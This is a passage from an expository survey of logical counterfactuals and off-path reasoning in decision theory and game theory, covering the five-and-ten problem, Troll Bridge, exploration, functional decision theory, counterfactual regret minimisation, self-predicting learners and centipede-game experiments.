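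*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which contains the original version of the problem, identifies the faulty step. The agent supposes that it acts, then infers that a successful search for a proof must have caused the act. In a causal graph, a modeller who sets the action by hand also cuts its links to its causes, which prevents this inference. Nobody had a good equivalent of this operation for logic.

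The conjecture in the title, which was Garrabrant's, implied that if one result has a short proof from a supposition and the opposite result has only a much longer one, the short proof gives the supposition's real consequence. Eisenstat's example can violate this as well, so preferring short proofs fails here even in principle. If the agent looks only at proofs up to length $n$, the length of the misleading proof grows with the logarithm of $n$. A proof that the action pays well must be longer than $n$, or the agent would find it and act on it.

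Both derivations depend on Löb's theorem, so another repair is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three common assumptions about knowledge or provability and to sentences that refer to themselves. The usual logics of knowledge make these assumptions and add that whatever an agent knows is true. $\Box S \to S$ then holds for every $S$, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every $S$, including false ones. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this inconsistency. Aumann's model also assumes that whatever a player knows is true, but his theorem is not affected because it doesn't need sentences about their own knowability.

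Without Löb's theorem, the five-and-ten derivation stops before step 6, but the earlier steps still hold. An agent that accepted $S$ for some other reason would take the five and make $S$ true.

A larger change is to replace proofs with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) does this for the related problem of whether an agent's properties will persist over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, but the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

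Maximising expected utility does not solve Troll Bridge. Suppose an agent is certain of whatever it can prove. It follows a probabilistic chicken rule, taking any action to which it assigns probability zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, it values crossing at −10 and wading at 0, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10, so it is certain that crossing is bad.

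This agent is making a mistake. If it assigned probability $q$ to the chicken rule being its reason for crossing, crossing would be worth $10(1-q) - 10q$, which is positive for any $q$ below one half. The derivation also works if the explosion means a loss of only a millionth of a unit, even though crossing would then be worth the risk at almost any $q$. The agent never weighs the risk because it has proved that crossing is certain to end in the explosion.

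*Troll Bridge* calls this result a catch-22 because the chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs but exposes it to the troll. The post describes spurious proofs as much more common, so it does not recommend dropping the rule without another way to block them.

### Learning by exploration

A little uncertainty often doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, according to MIRI, although many people's first reaction is that an agent can never be completely certain of what it will do. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the banknotes can still go through the derivation for that case. Even when uncertainty gives the untaken action a defined value, that value may not be reasonable, as the cosmic ray example shows.

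A stronger measure is to have the agent take every action now and then. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why doubt alone is not enough. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting simulated traders bet on them. A trader can bet on what the agent would get if it took the ten, but the bet is cancelled if the agent takes the five. A wealthy trader can therefore predict a terrible payoff for taking the ten in every round. The agent keeps taking the five, so the bets are always cancelled and the trader never loses money.

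A reader suggested forcing the inductor to give every action at least some minimum probability. The reply was that the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten, so expecting to take it is not enough. If the agent explores at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the trader does lose money, and the agent learns to take the ten in all but a small fraction of rounds.

An agent that explores will eventually try something disastrous if it makes enough decisions. One of Garrabrant's examples is an agent that shuts itself off. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

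Garrabrant's main objection is that exploring an action and choosing it can have different results. He adds a reward for being expected to take the five, paid by a predictor that knows only as much as the agent does. Suppose the agent gets the value of the note it takes, plus 100 times the probability that the predictor gives to the five. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so its forecast is the same whichever note the agent tries, and the ten always pays 5 more than the five. The agent learns to take the ten almost always, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent ends up with about 10 instead of the roughly 105 it would have got by settling on the five.

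MIRI gives a less artificial case. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft may benefit them, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. If the applicant were normally willing to steal, the interviewer wouldn't hire them. Exploration gives the agent evidence about a single departure from its policy, but it can mislead the agent about what would happen if the policy were different.

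*Troll Bridge* also has a version for exploring agents, in which the troll treats random exploration as a dumb reason to cross. An agent that combines exploration with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the proof that crossing is bad and stops. This argument does not apply to a typical reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and does not reason about its own program. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

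Gurkenglas's proposal of infinitesimal probabilities is meant to keep the benefits of exploration without its drawbacks. The agent always takes each note with at least a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. If it proved $S$, it would take the five with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and expect $5(1-\varepsilon) = 5 - 5\varepsilon$, but it would actually average $5(1-\varepsilon) + 10\varepsilon = 5 + 5\varepsilon$. Proving $S$ would therefore no longer make $S$ true.

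Garrabrant answered with a case in which the agent has a twin that runs the same program and faces the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that they will act alike. If $p$ is the probability of taking the ten, its payoff is $5(1-p) + 10p = 5 + 5p$. But it can also prove by the five-and-ten derivation that the twin takes the five, which makes its payoff $5(1-p) = 5 - 5p$. The agent ignores any proof about its own choice, because it always leaves a chance of acting differently, but it still relies on proofs about the twin. If it takes the five whenever its proofs conflict, so does the twin, which completes the derivation.

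Gurkenglas replied that the twin also has a small chance of slipping, so the agent can prove neither that the twin takes the five nor that the two will act alike. This resolves the example as long as the agent applies its doubts about itself to everything that reasons as it does.

### Supposing a different program

An agent might also avoid spurious proofs by supposing that it has different code, in line with Jessica Taylor's view that source code depends on policy. The five-and-ten derivation starts from the code of an agent that takes the five, so it doesn't apply when the agent supposes its code is different. Taylor concluded that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

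Demski doubted that an agent makes good decisions by supposing that its code is different. An agent with different code must have had different programmers, or programmers who wrote something else, and Taylor accepted that the supposition changes the past in this way. But suppose an agent has often chosen between left and right, and left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world in which its program goes right despite this experience. That world may be very different from the real one. Going right might pay 100 there instead of 5, and the agent would then go right in the real world and get 5 instead of 10.

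Taylor replied that the usual alternative is even stranger, because it requires imagining that a program known to choose the best option picks right when left is obviously better. She did not claim to have a finished theory, and she thought Troll Bridge might be a problem for her approach, depending on how the agent imagines its code changing.

In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, the agent keeps its program fixed and asks what would follow if the program gave a different output for the same input. This is the alternative that Taylor finds strange. A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, which philosophers call a counterpossible supposition. In a 2021 conversation, *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski said that evidential decision theory fails on Troll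 Bridge, while variants of functional decision theory often succeed.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that nobody has a good model of how to suppose the impossible, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares flag this as the theory's main open question. Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, for example when they assume that there is a largest prime in order to refute the idea, but in such proofs they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasoned this way, "if my program output 'ten', I would get ten dollars" and "if my program output 'ten', I would get nothing" would both be true, which is the same problem that the material conditional raises.

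To prevent this, the agent would have to stop drawing some conclusions that follow from its assumptions. Schwarz points out that its degrees of belief would then no longer obey the laws of probability. It would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while denying something they imply. It would also have to decide how much else changes when it supposes that the theory recommends a different act. For example, the theory might actually recommend $B$ in one problem and $B'$ in another, while the agent supposes that it recommends $A$ in the first. Unless the agent can assume that the theory still recommends $B'$ in the second, it may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

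Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses $A$", which is false but not impossible. This is close to Taylor's proposal, and Demski's objection applies to it too. An agent that takes the five when the ten is available may differ from the real agent in other ways, so the agent needs a rule about which differences to ignore when making the supposition.

The dispute was still open in July 2026, when *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* appeared on LessWrong. Its main example is a predictor who threatens to reveal a victim's embarrassing secret unless the victim pays \$100, and who threatens only people he expects to pay. Functional decision theory advises refusing even after the threat has arrived, because a program that refuses would probably never have received it. The post argues that this advice makes sense only with an additional claim about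 reality, such as that there are other branches of reality in which the agent's refusal prevents the threat, or that the agent is really an abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world. The post's sequence, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, ends by arguing that the necessary metaphysics is true.

A defender of functional decision theory could answer that every theory of choice has agents suppose something impossible, since they will perform only one act. The post replies in a footnote that an agent considering taking the ten could make the supposition consistent by taking it, while the blackmail victim has to suppose something that would make its own present situation impossible.

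Wei Dai agreed in a comment that the metaphysics of logical counterfactuals is unclear. He thought one can believe that all possible worlds exist, but that it seems to make no sense to say impossible ones do. He described progress in the field as "significantly stalled".

### How far the problem reaches

The footnote's distinction also helps show what the five-and-ten problem implies for payoffs off the equilibrium path. The agent can safely suppose that it takes the ten, but it runs into trouble if it also assumes everything it knows about its own program, including facts that imply it takes the five. A commenter on Slepnev's post concluded that the theory in which the agent looks for arguments should leave out the rule leading from arguments to actions. Without that rule, the agent can still replace the call to itself in the world program with "ten" and get the answer, 10, even if it is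 certain that it will take the five.

The derivations therefore show that an agent should not use every true or provable "if I did $a$" sentence as its payoff function, but not that an agent with certainty about itself can't evaluate a deviation. MIRI likewise uses the problem only to show that the idea of an action's consequences is unclear even when everything is known. It doesn't expect future machines to have great difficulty inferring their own actions.

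Leaving out self-knowledge does cause problems when the world contains other programs that resemble the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may use its own differently written copy of the agent. The world program then has no second call to the agent to replace, so the agent has to reason about its own program to discover that the copy will give the same answer.

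## 1993 to 2026: programs that search and learn beyond their own policy

Agents that look for proofs about their own code are mostly thought experiments, but programs that play poker or learn by trial and error are in daily use. They too have to assign a value to actions their policies do not take. A program can compute this value if it has the rules of the game, but if it has to learn the payoffs, it may never get the evidence it needs.

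### Counterfactual value

Many of the strongest poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. The program plays against itself for many rounds. After each round, it calculates how much better or worse each available move at every information set would have done than its current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total called regret. In the next round it chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

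Comparing whole strategies would take too long, because their number grows exponentially with the number of decisions. CFR therefore scores each information set separately. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, give the counterfactual value of move $a$ at information set $I$ for player $i$ as

$$v_I(a;\pi) = \sum_{h \in I,\; z} P(h;\pi_{-i})\, P(ha, z;\pi)\, u_i(z).$$

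Here $\pi$ stands for everyone's current strategies, $h$ runs over the positions in $I$, and $z$ runs over the ways the game can end. $P(h;\pi_{-i})$ is the probability that chance and the other players make the moves leading to $h$. $P(ha,z;\pi)$ is the probability of getting from $h$ to $z$ if the player makes move $a$ and everyone then follows $\pi$. The formula leaves out the player's own probability of making the moves that lead to $I$, which amounts to treating it as 1, as if the player had tried to get there.

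A game with three cards shows why this matters. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a king, a queen and a jack. A bet is one more chip, and the higher card wins. Suppose the program holds the queen, moves first and always bets. It never checks (passes without betting), so it never has to answer a bet made after its own check. Suppose also that after a check the opponent would always bet with the king and would bet half the time with the jack. Each card is equally likely to be the opponent's, so the two positions in this information set have weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, while folding loses one chip in either case:

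$$v(\text{call}) = \tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac14(2) = -0.5, \qquad v(\text{fold}) = \tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(-1) = -0.75.$$

Including the chance of being dealt the queen would multiply both numbers by one third, which doesn't affect the comparison. If the program's current plan after a check is to fold, calling gains 0.25 of regret per round, so the plan shifts towards calling even though the program never checks. If the formula also included the program's own probability of checking, both values would be zero and the plan would never improve.

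The program's belief about the opponent's card avoids the zero-probability problem for the same reason. If the program checks with probability $c$, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $\tfrac12 c / (\tfrac12 c + \tfrac14 c)$ that the opponent holds the king. The $c$ cancels, as the tremble did in Selten's approach, and leaves 2/3. CFR omits $c$, so it gets 2/3 even when $c$ is zero. This works because the program remembers its own moves, so every position in an information set follows the same moves by the program and has its probability multiplied by the same $c$.

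Counterfactual values still can't distinguish between moves at an information set if the other players' strategies rule out every position in it. $P(h;\pi_{-i})$ is then zero for each of those positions, so every move there has counterfactual value zero. In the entry game, "stay out, fight" therefore produces no positive regret, because the entrant would lose by entering and both of the incumbent's replies have counterfactual value zero. If both firms choose at random instead, the entrant enters half the time. Fighting then has a counterfactual value of −0.5 for the incumbent and accommodating has a value of 0.5, so the incumbent switches to accommodating.

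How well such a program answers an opponent's mistake thus depends on how often it encountered that mistake while computing its strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, an exact equilibrium strategy still guarantees its usual average result whatever the opponent does, so a weak reply to a blunder only misses a chance to gain more. Equilibrium strategies don't offer this guarantee in games with more players or partly shared interests.

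### Which deviations a program compares

CFR tests a strategy against only some alternatives, or deviations. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the main kinds with the example of a driver who receives recommended routes through a city. In a causal deviation, the driver follows the recommendations until reaching some part of the city, then ignores them for the rest of the trip. In an action deviation, the driver departs from them at a single intersection, then follows them again. In a counterfactual deviation, the driver ignores them until reaching some part of the city, then follows them from there. The 2021 paper also allows a change of move on reaching that part of the city, and CFR tests this kind of deviation.

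The agent that chooses between A and B twice shows how much depends on the kind of deviation. Suppose it can now see its first choice when making the second, and its policy is to choose A in every situation:

| Deviation from "always A" | Choices made | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | A, A | 5 |
| **Action deviation at the first choice** | B, A | 0 |
| **Action deviation after a first A** | A, B | 0 |
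| **Causal deviation from the start** | B, B | 10 |
| **Counterfactual deviation aimed at the choice after a first B** | B, B | 10 |

A program that compares only action deviations would find nothing wrong with "always A". Morrill and colleagues link this weakness to ordinary policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities to increase reward and are implicitly tied to action deviations. CFR, like the one-shot deviation test, finds the mistake in the plan for what to do after a first B. Once CFR corrects that choice, starting with B is worth 10.

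There are also games in which no counterfactual deviation is profitable but a causal or action deviation is, and no class of deviations that a program can test with a reasonable amount of computation covers all the others. The paper originally claimed that counterfactual deviations at least cover external ones, which replace the whole strategy with a fixed alternative. MacQueen refuted this with a counterexample published in 2022, and the corrected version adds a condition called observable sequential rationality. This condition adapts Kreps and Wilson's requirement of good play at every information set to repeated play judged in hindsight, and CFR meets it.

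Researchers studying causal deviations also had to decide whether a strategy should specify moves for positions that the player cannot reach by following it. If a mediator recommends a strategy that omits those moves, a player that disobeys receives no further advice. Bernhard von Stengel, who introduced the equilibrium concept with Françoise Forges, told Morrill's group that he and Forges had meant players to keep receiving recommendations after disobeying. Most AI researchers had adopted the version in which the advice stops.

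The 2021 paper restores the advice and lets the deviating player decide at each information set whether to look at it. The player may follow the recommended move without seeing it, replace it without seeing it, or look first and then choose. A player that looks every time must remember every recommendation, so with three moves per decision there are $3^5 = 243$ possible memories after five decisions. Restricting when the player may look keeps this number manageable. In tests on benchmark games, richer classes of deviation usually led to better play, and the richest of the restricted classes often did nearly as well as the full set.

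### False beliefs that play never tests

In the card game, CFR used the opponent's strategy to calculate what would follow a check. Players who know each other only from experience lack this information about moves nobody makes. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described the stable results of such learning in 1993 as self-confirming equilibria. Let $\hat\sigma^i_{-i}$ be what player $i$ believes about the others' strategies. The strategies $\sigma$ are self-confirming if every player's strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs wherever it expects to move, and if for every outcome $z$

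$$P(z;\sigma_i,\hat\sigma^i_{-i}) = P(z;\sigma).$$

Each player therefore predicts what it will observe correctly, but may be wrong about everything else.

In the entry game, "stay out, accommodate" is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is self-confirming if the entrant wrongly believes that entry would start a price war. The entrant always correctly predicts that it will stay out and get 0.

An outsider who saw only the play could not distinguish this from the Nash equilibrium "stay out, fight". With three players, a false belief can support an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces, as David Kreps and Fudenberg showed with a game shaped like Selten's horse. Suppose each player gets 1 if players 1 and 2 both go across. If either goes down, player 3 chooses left, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing, or right, which gives player 2 a payoff of 3 and player 1 nothing. Let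 $r$ be the probability of right. Going across is best for player 1 if $3(1-r) \leq 1$, which requires $r$ to be at least 2/3, and best for player 2 if $3r \leq 1$, which requires $r$ to be at most 1/3. No value of $r$ satisfies both. But if player 1 expects right and player 2 expects left, both go across, player 3 never moves, and neither finds out that the other disagrees.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, ask which of these mistakes survive if players know one another's payoffs. In their refinement, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, a player must expect each other player to act in that player's own interest at every information set that player's strategy does not rule out. The incumbent's strategy does not rule out entry, so the entrant must expect the incumbent to accommodate, and enters. In the three-player game, if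 right is better for player 3 whoever went down, players 1 and 2 must both expect player 3 to choose right, and player 2 goes down. Players 1 and 2 can still disagree about player 3's choice if player 3's best reply depends on who went down, because they may differ on what player 3 would believe.

The refinement lets players expect anything of a player who has already departed from its own strategy. This preserves the bad equilibrium in Osborne and Rubinstein's game, in which player 1 stops at once and each player gets 1, instead of going on towards 3 each. Dekel and colleagues defend this leniency by arguing that players may have small doubts about each other's payoffs. Suppose an ordinary player 1 always stops, but there is a one in a thousand chance that player 1 has unusual payoffs and always goes on. If player 1 goes on, it follows from Bayes' rule that player 1 is certainly the unusual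 kind, however small the initial chance. Player 2 may then reasonably expect a selfish last move from player 1 and end the game. Under Battigalli's principle, by contrast, players should look for a rational explanation of the deviation for as long as possible. The two positions differ on whether a surprised player should first question its assumptions about the deviator's beliefs or about the deviator's payoffs.

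### Language models and the realised path

Language-model agents that play repeatedly against one another also have to learn from what happens. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain conditions their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium without special training ("zero-shot"). The agents see every past move, and the game has no last round.

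Standard theorems of this kind assume that players respond perfectly to their beliefs, which language models do not do. Kang assumes instead that an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy at random, according to how probable it thinks each hypothesis is, and plays a best reply to it. If the hypotheses have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most

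$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

compared with a best reply to all its beliefs together. $D$ is the probability that two random draws would differ. For two equally likely hypotheses it is 0.5, and for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02, so the agent's randomness matters less as it becomes surer of its opponent.

The theorem implies that after enough rounds, some approximate Nash equilibrium would produce nearly the same future play as the agents' strategies. It doesn't imply that the strategies themselves are close to that equilibrium. Kang notes that disagreement can persist about histories that never occur. Two agents may cooperate forever because each expects the other to punish a defection permanently, even if neither would.

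A further assumption removes much of this problem for agents that draw hypotheses in this way. The true strategy must be on the agent's list, and play must keep revealing differences between it and every false one. "Always cooperate" and "cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever" produce the same moves as long as everyone cooperates, so a list with both fails the condition. The theorem also requires every strategy on the list to give every move some minimum probability. If the real players do occasionally make moves their strategies would otherwise avoid, someone will eventually defect and the response will separate the two hypotheses, much as Osborne's occasional experiments would reveal the incumbent's reply.

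Kang's experiments used copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with 200 rounds per match and 20 matches per setting. The first test scored agents on playing equilibrium actions in rounds 161 to 180, and any of several equilibria counted. Agents that simply chose a move scored 0% in two of the games, while agents prompted to predict the opponent's next move before acting scored 100% in all five. In a harder test, the prompt told each agent to expect a particular cooperative strategy from the other. The predict-first method then followed the cooperative path only in the prisoner's dilemma, while a method that drew hypotheses and simulated future rounds scored between 92.5% and 98% in all five games. When agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, this second method's score rose to 98% in Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game, and fell to between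 71% and 81% in the other four.

These results depend on both the model and the added procedure for drawing hypotheses and simulating play. The scores count only moves the agents made, so a pair that cooperates throughout gets full marks in the prisoner's dilemma whether or not either agent would punish a defection. To find out, someone would have to replace one agent's move with a defection and see how the other responds.

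### Learners that predict their own actions

An agent may also have to learn what it would do itself. One approach starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans the best course of action. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later behaviour instead of planning it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe it as having two separate models. One, $\xi$, predicts what the environment will do after each action, and the other, $\zeta$, predicts the agent's own actions. After a history $h$, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

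$$Q(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\, r(e) + \gamma\, V(h\,a\,e)\big],$$

where $e$ is what the agent observes next, $r(e)$ is the reward in it, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V$ is the value of carrying on as $\zeta$ predicts.

Suppose $\zeta$ gives action $a$ probability zero. The agent can still predict the immediate result of $a$, because the environment model takes $a$ as an input and does not divide by its probability. The problem arises one step later, in $V$, which depends on what the agent would do after $a$. The agent predicts this with its self-model, a weighted mixture of possible policies. If it updates the weights by Bayes' rule after $a$, it has to divide by $\zeta(a \mid h) = 0$, so it has no prediction of its later actions.

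If some policy in the mixture gives $a$ a small probability, the mixture makes a prediction, but it may be wrong. Suppose the agent with the two choices has always chosen A and concludes that it would choose A even after a first B. It then values starting with B at 0, so it keeps choosing A to get 5. If it ever did start with B, its environment model would show that a second B is worth 10, and it would choose B again. Like the entrant that believes in the price war, the agent never discovers that its belief is false, because it never starts with B. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI under further assumptions, one of which must fail in this example.

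Meulemans and colleagues replace the two models with one. Their agents consider whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. A single mixture $\rho$ over these universes then predicts both, and the predicted result of an action is

$$\rho(e \mid h,a) = \frac{\rho(h\,a\,e)}{\rho(h\,a)}.$$

If the agent is certain not to do $a$, the denominator is zero, so here the zero-probability problem affects even the immediate result. The paper therefore requires "a grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture must give every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

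This guarantees that the value exists, but the value can still lead the agent to choose badly. In the choice between the banknotes, the agent might give probability 0.999 to a universe in which it always takes the five and gets five dollars. The remaining 0.001 goes to a random universe, in which it takes either note with equal probability and receives nothing, one, five or ten dollars with equal probability. The agent can take the ten only in the random universe, so it values the ten at the average of these amounts, four dollars, and takes the five.

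A better stock of hypotheses can correct this. Add a universe in which the notes pay what they should and the agent chooses by tossing a coin, with probability 0.01 taken from the first universe. The ten is then worth

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 4}{0.011} \approx 9.45$$

dollars. Experience with the five also helps. Each time the agent takes the five and gets five dollars, the coin-toss universe becomes four times as probable relative to the random one, which predicts that payment only a quarter of the time. But a universe that is the same except that the ten is a forgery keeps its initial weight relative to the coin-toss universe until the agent takes the ten.

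The paper also considers a causal version, in which the agent updates its beliefs about the universe from its observations but not from its own actions. This avoids dividing by the probability $\rho$ assigns to the action. Each universe must then specify what would follow an action that the agent never takes in it, which a probability distribution over histories alone does not do.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version, partly because today's language models also estimate conditional probabilities and partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible. If an agent thinks that a similar agent will make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma with probability $s$, cooperating is worth $3s$ and defecting $5 - 4s$, so it cooperates when $s$ is at least 5/7. What the agent expects from others then depends partly on its model of itself, and a mistake in that model can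 change the value of every option.

### What exploration measures

Occasionally taking the ten would expose the supposed forgery. Exploration works less well when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as to its individual actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. They treat the car the same either way, and careful driving may look better because it causes fewer accidents. Once the cars are common and people know they are always careful, drivers cut them off, so careful driving takes longer and loses some of its safety benefit.

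The paper's version of Newcomb's problem puts numbers on the difference. Let $p$ be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor knows $p$ but not the individual choice, and fills the opaque box with that probability. One box is then worth $10p$ on average and two boxes are worth $10p + 5$, so two boxes are better by 5 whatever $p$ is. The policy as a whole is worth

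$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p,$$

which increases with $p$. An agent that takes one box nine times in ten finds that one box brings 9 and two bring 14. Both estimates are correct for that policy. If it responds by taking two boxes nine times in ten, its average payoff falls from 9.5 to 5.5.

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a value for each action and come to choose the action with the highest value. They prove that if such an agent keeps exploring, and if its estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, then that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is best given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only taking two boxes is ratifiable. If the agent stops exploring, its values need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, and it can settle on one box. It then gets 10 instead of 5 because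 it never learns that a single departure would increase its payoff.

One ratifiable policy can also be worse than another. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that draws its moves from the agent's own policy, and each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$ and nothing otherwise. An agent that almost always chooses $b$ will almost always get nothing when it tries $a$, because its opponent almost always chooses $b$ too. The agent therefore stays with $b$, even though always choosing $a$ would about double its payoff.

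In some problems the learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to it. Survival is worth 10, so each city is worth 10 times the probability of choosing the other. Whichever city the agent favours looks worse, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each half the time. A common type of learner takes the best-looking action except for occasional random exploration. It never mixes evenly, so it cannot settle on that policy. Other learners approximate the right mixture in a variant of the problem if they reduce their randomness slowly enough. The paper also constructs a three-action problem in which these learners fail to settle too.

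An action's value depends on the policy in force when the agent tries it, so the timing of exploration can affect what the agent learns. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem averages its payoffs over its whole past, and has mostly taken one box while $p$ was 0.9 and two boxes while $p$ was 0.1. It estimates about 9 for one box and 6 for two, although it would find two boxes better at any fixed $p$.

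An agent could instead learn values for whole policies and so estimate $5 + 5p$ directly. Bell and colleagues think this would avoid the problem in principle, but leave open how practical it is. They also expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy, as a self-driving car's surroundings do, and hope ordinary learning methods can be extended to detect and correct the resulting errors.

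## 1992 to 2026: what people and language models believe after an unexpected move

Theorists disagree about what a player should conclude from an unexpected move. Selten treated it as a slip that reveals nothing about the player who made it, while Stalnaker allowed an opponent to suspect that a player who had made one strange move would make another. Experiments can show what people conclude and whether they are right. Many experimenters began with Rosenthal's centipede game, which turned out to be poorly suited to the question.

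### Stopping and passing in the centipede game

In 1992, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* reported how people play the game for money. In their version, a player could stop and take the larger share of a growing pile, or pass the pile to the other player. According to an account from Caltech, each first mover met every second mover only once, so nobody could profit from what they had learned about an opponent. Someone who took the money at the first move of all ten games would have left with \$7, made up of 40 cents per game and \$3 for showing up, while one participant left with \$75.

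Under backward induction, the first mover should take the money at once. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, this happened in 7% of games with four moves, 1% with six moves and 15% in a version with higher stakes. The site describes two explanations for passing. Some players may be altruists who like to see the other player earn more, and selfish players who suspect this have a reason to pass as well. Players may also make errors, such as pressing the wrong key or trying out different strategies.

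Later experiments used larger sums, with a pile that doubles at every move:

| | Stop at move 1 | Stop at move 2 | Stop at move 3 | Stop at move 4 | Stop at move 5 | Stop at move 6 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gets** | \$4 | \$2 | \$16 | \$8 | \$64 | \$32 | \$256 |
| **Player 2 gets** | \$1 | \$8 | \$4 | \$32 | \$16 | \$128 | \$64 |

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, gave the centipede game to highly ranked chess players, who are used to working backwards from future positions. Player 1 stopped at the first move in 69% of the pairs. The data cover 211 pairs, according to *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a Causal Methods teaching page. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first stopped at the first move, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, the next title down. Among students, only 7.5% stopped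 at the first move.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment at two American chess tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. The two players in each pair sat in separate rooms, didn't know each other's identity and sent their moves by instant message. Only 3.9% of the 102 first movers stopped on their first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Nearly 45% of the games reached at least the fifth move.

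Levitt and colleagues also tested whether their players could reason backwards at all. In their "race to 100", two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins \$10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. In the same way, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on back to 10. The second mover can therefore win by answering every number $n$ with $10 - n$. Neither altruism nor doubts about the opponent's intelligence should affect how people play, since one player gets everything and the winning method works against any opponent.

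In 57.3% of the pairs, a player found the method at the first opportunity and stuck to it. When the players could add numbers up to 10, which makes the winning totals 1, 12, 23 and so on, the share fell to 12.6%. Fifteen people played perfectly in both versions. Those who moved first in the centipede game had ten chances in total to stop at the first move, and never did.

### Why the stopping rate is hard to interpret

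Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute their result to both how rational players are and how rational they think their opponents are. They also had students and chess players play the game ten times in a laboratory. Chess players quickly converged on stopping at once when they played each other, but students did not. When students faced chess players, immediate stopping became ten times as common. Students presumably don't reason much better against chess players, so it seems their expectations changed.

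A small calculation shows how much can depend on such expectations. Suppose a selfish player 1 thinks that player 2 will pass at move 2 with probability $c$, and plans to stop at move 3. Passing at move 1 is then worth

$$2(1-c) + 16c = 2 + 14c$$

dollars, which is more than the \$4 from stopping if $c$ is above one seventh. In the games that Levitt and colleagues observed, about 90% of second movers passed, which makes passing worth \$14.60 even with this cautious plan. First movers who passed actually averaged \$44.85. Among players who expect nearly everyone to stop at move 2, stopping at move 1 is the better choice. Both groups of chess players could therefore have been making sensible choices, given what they expected of each other.

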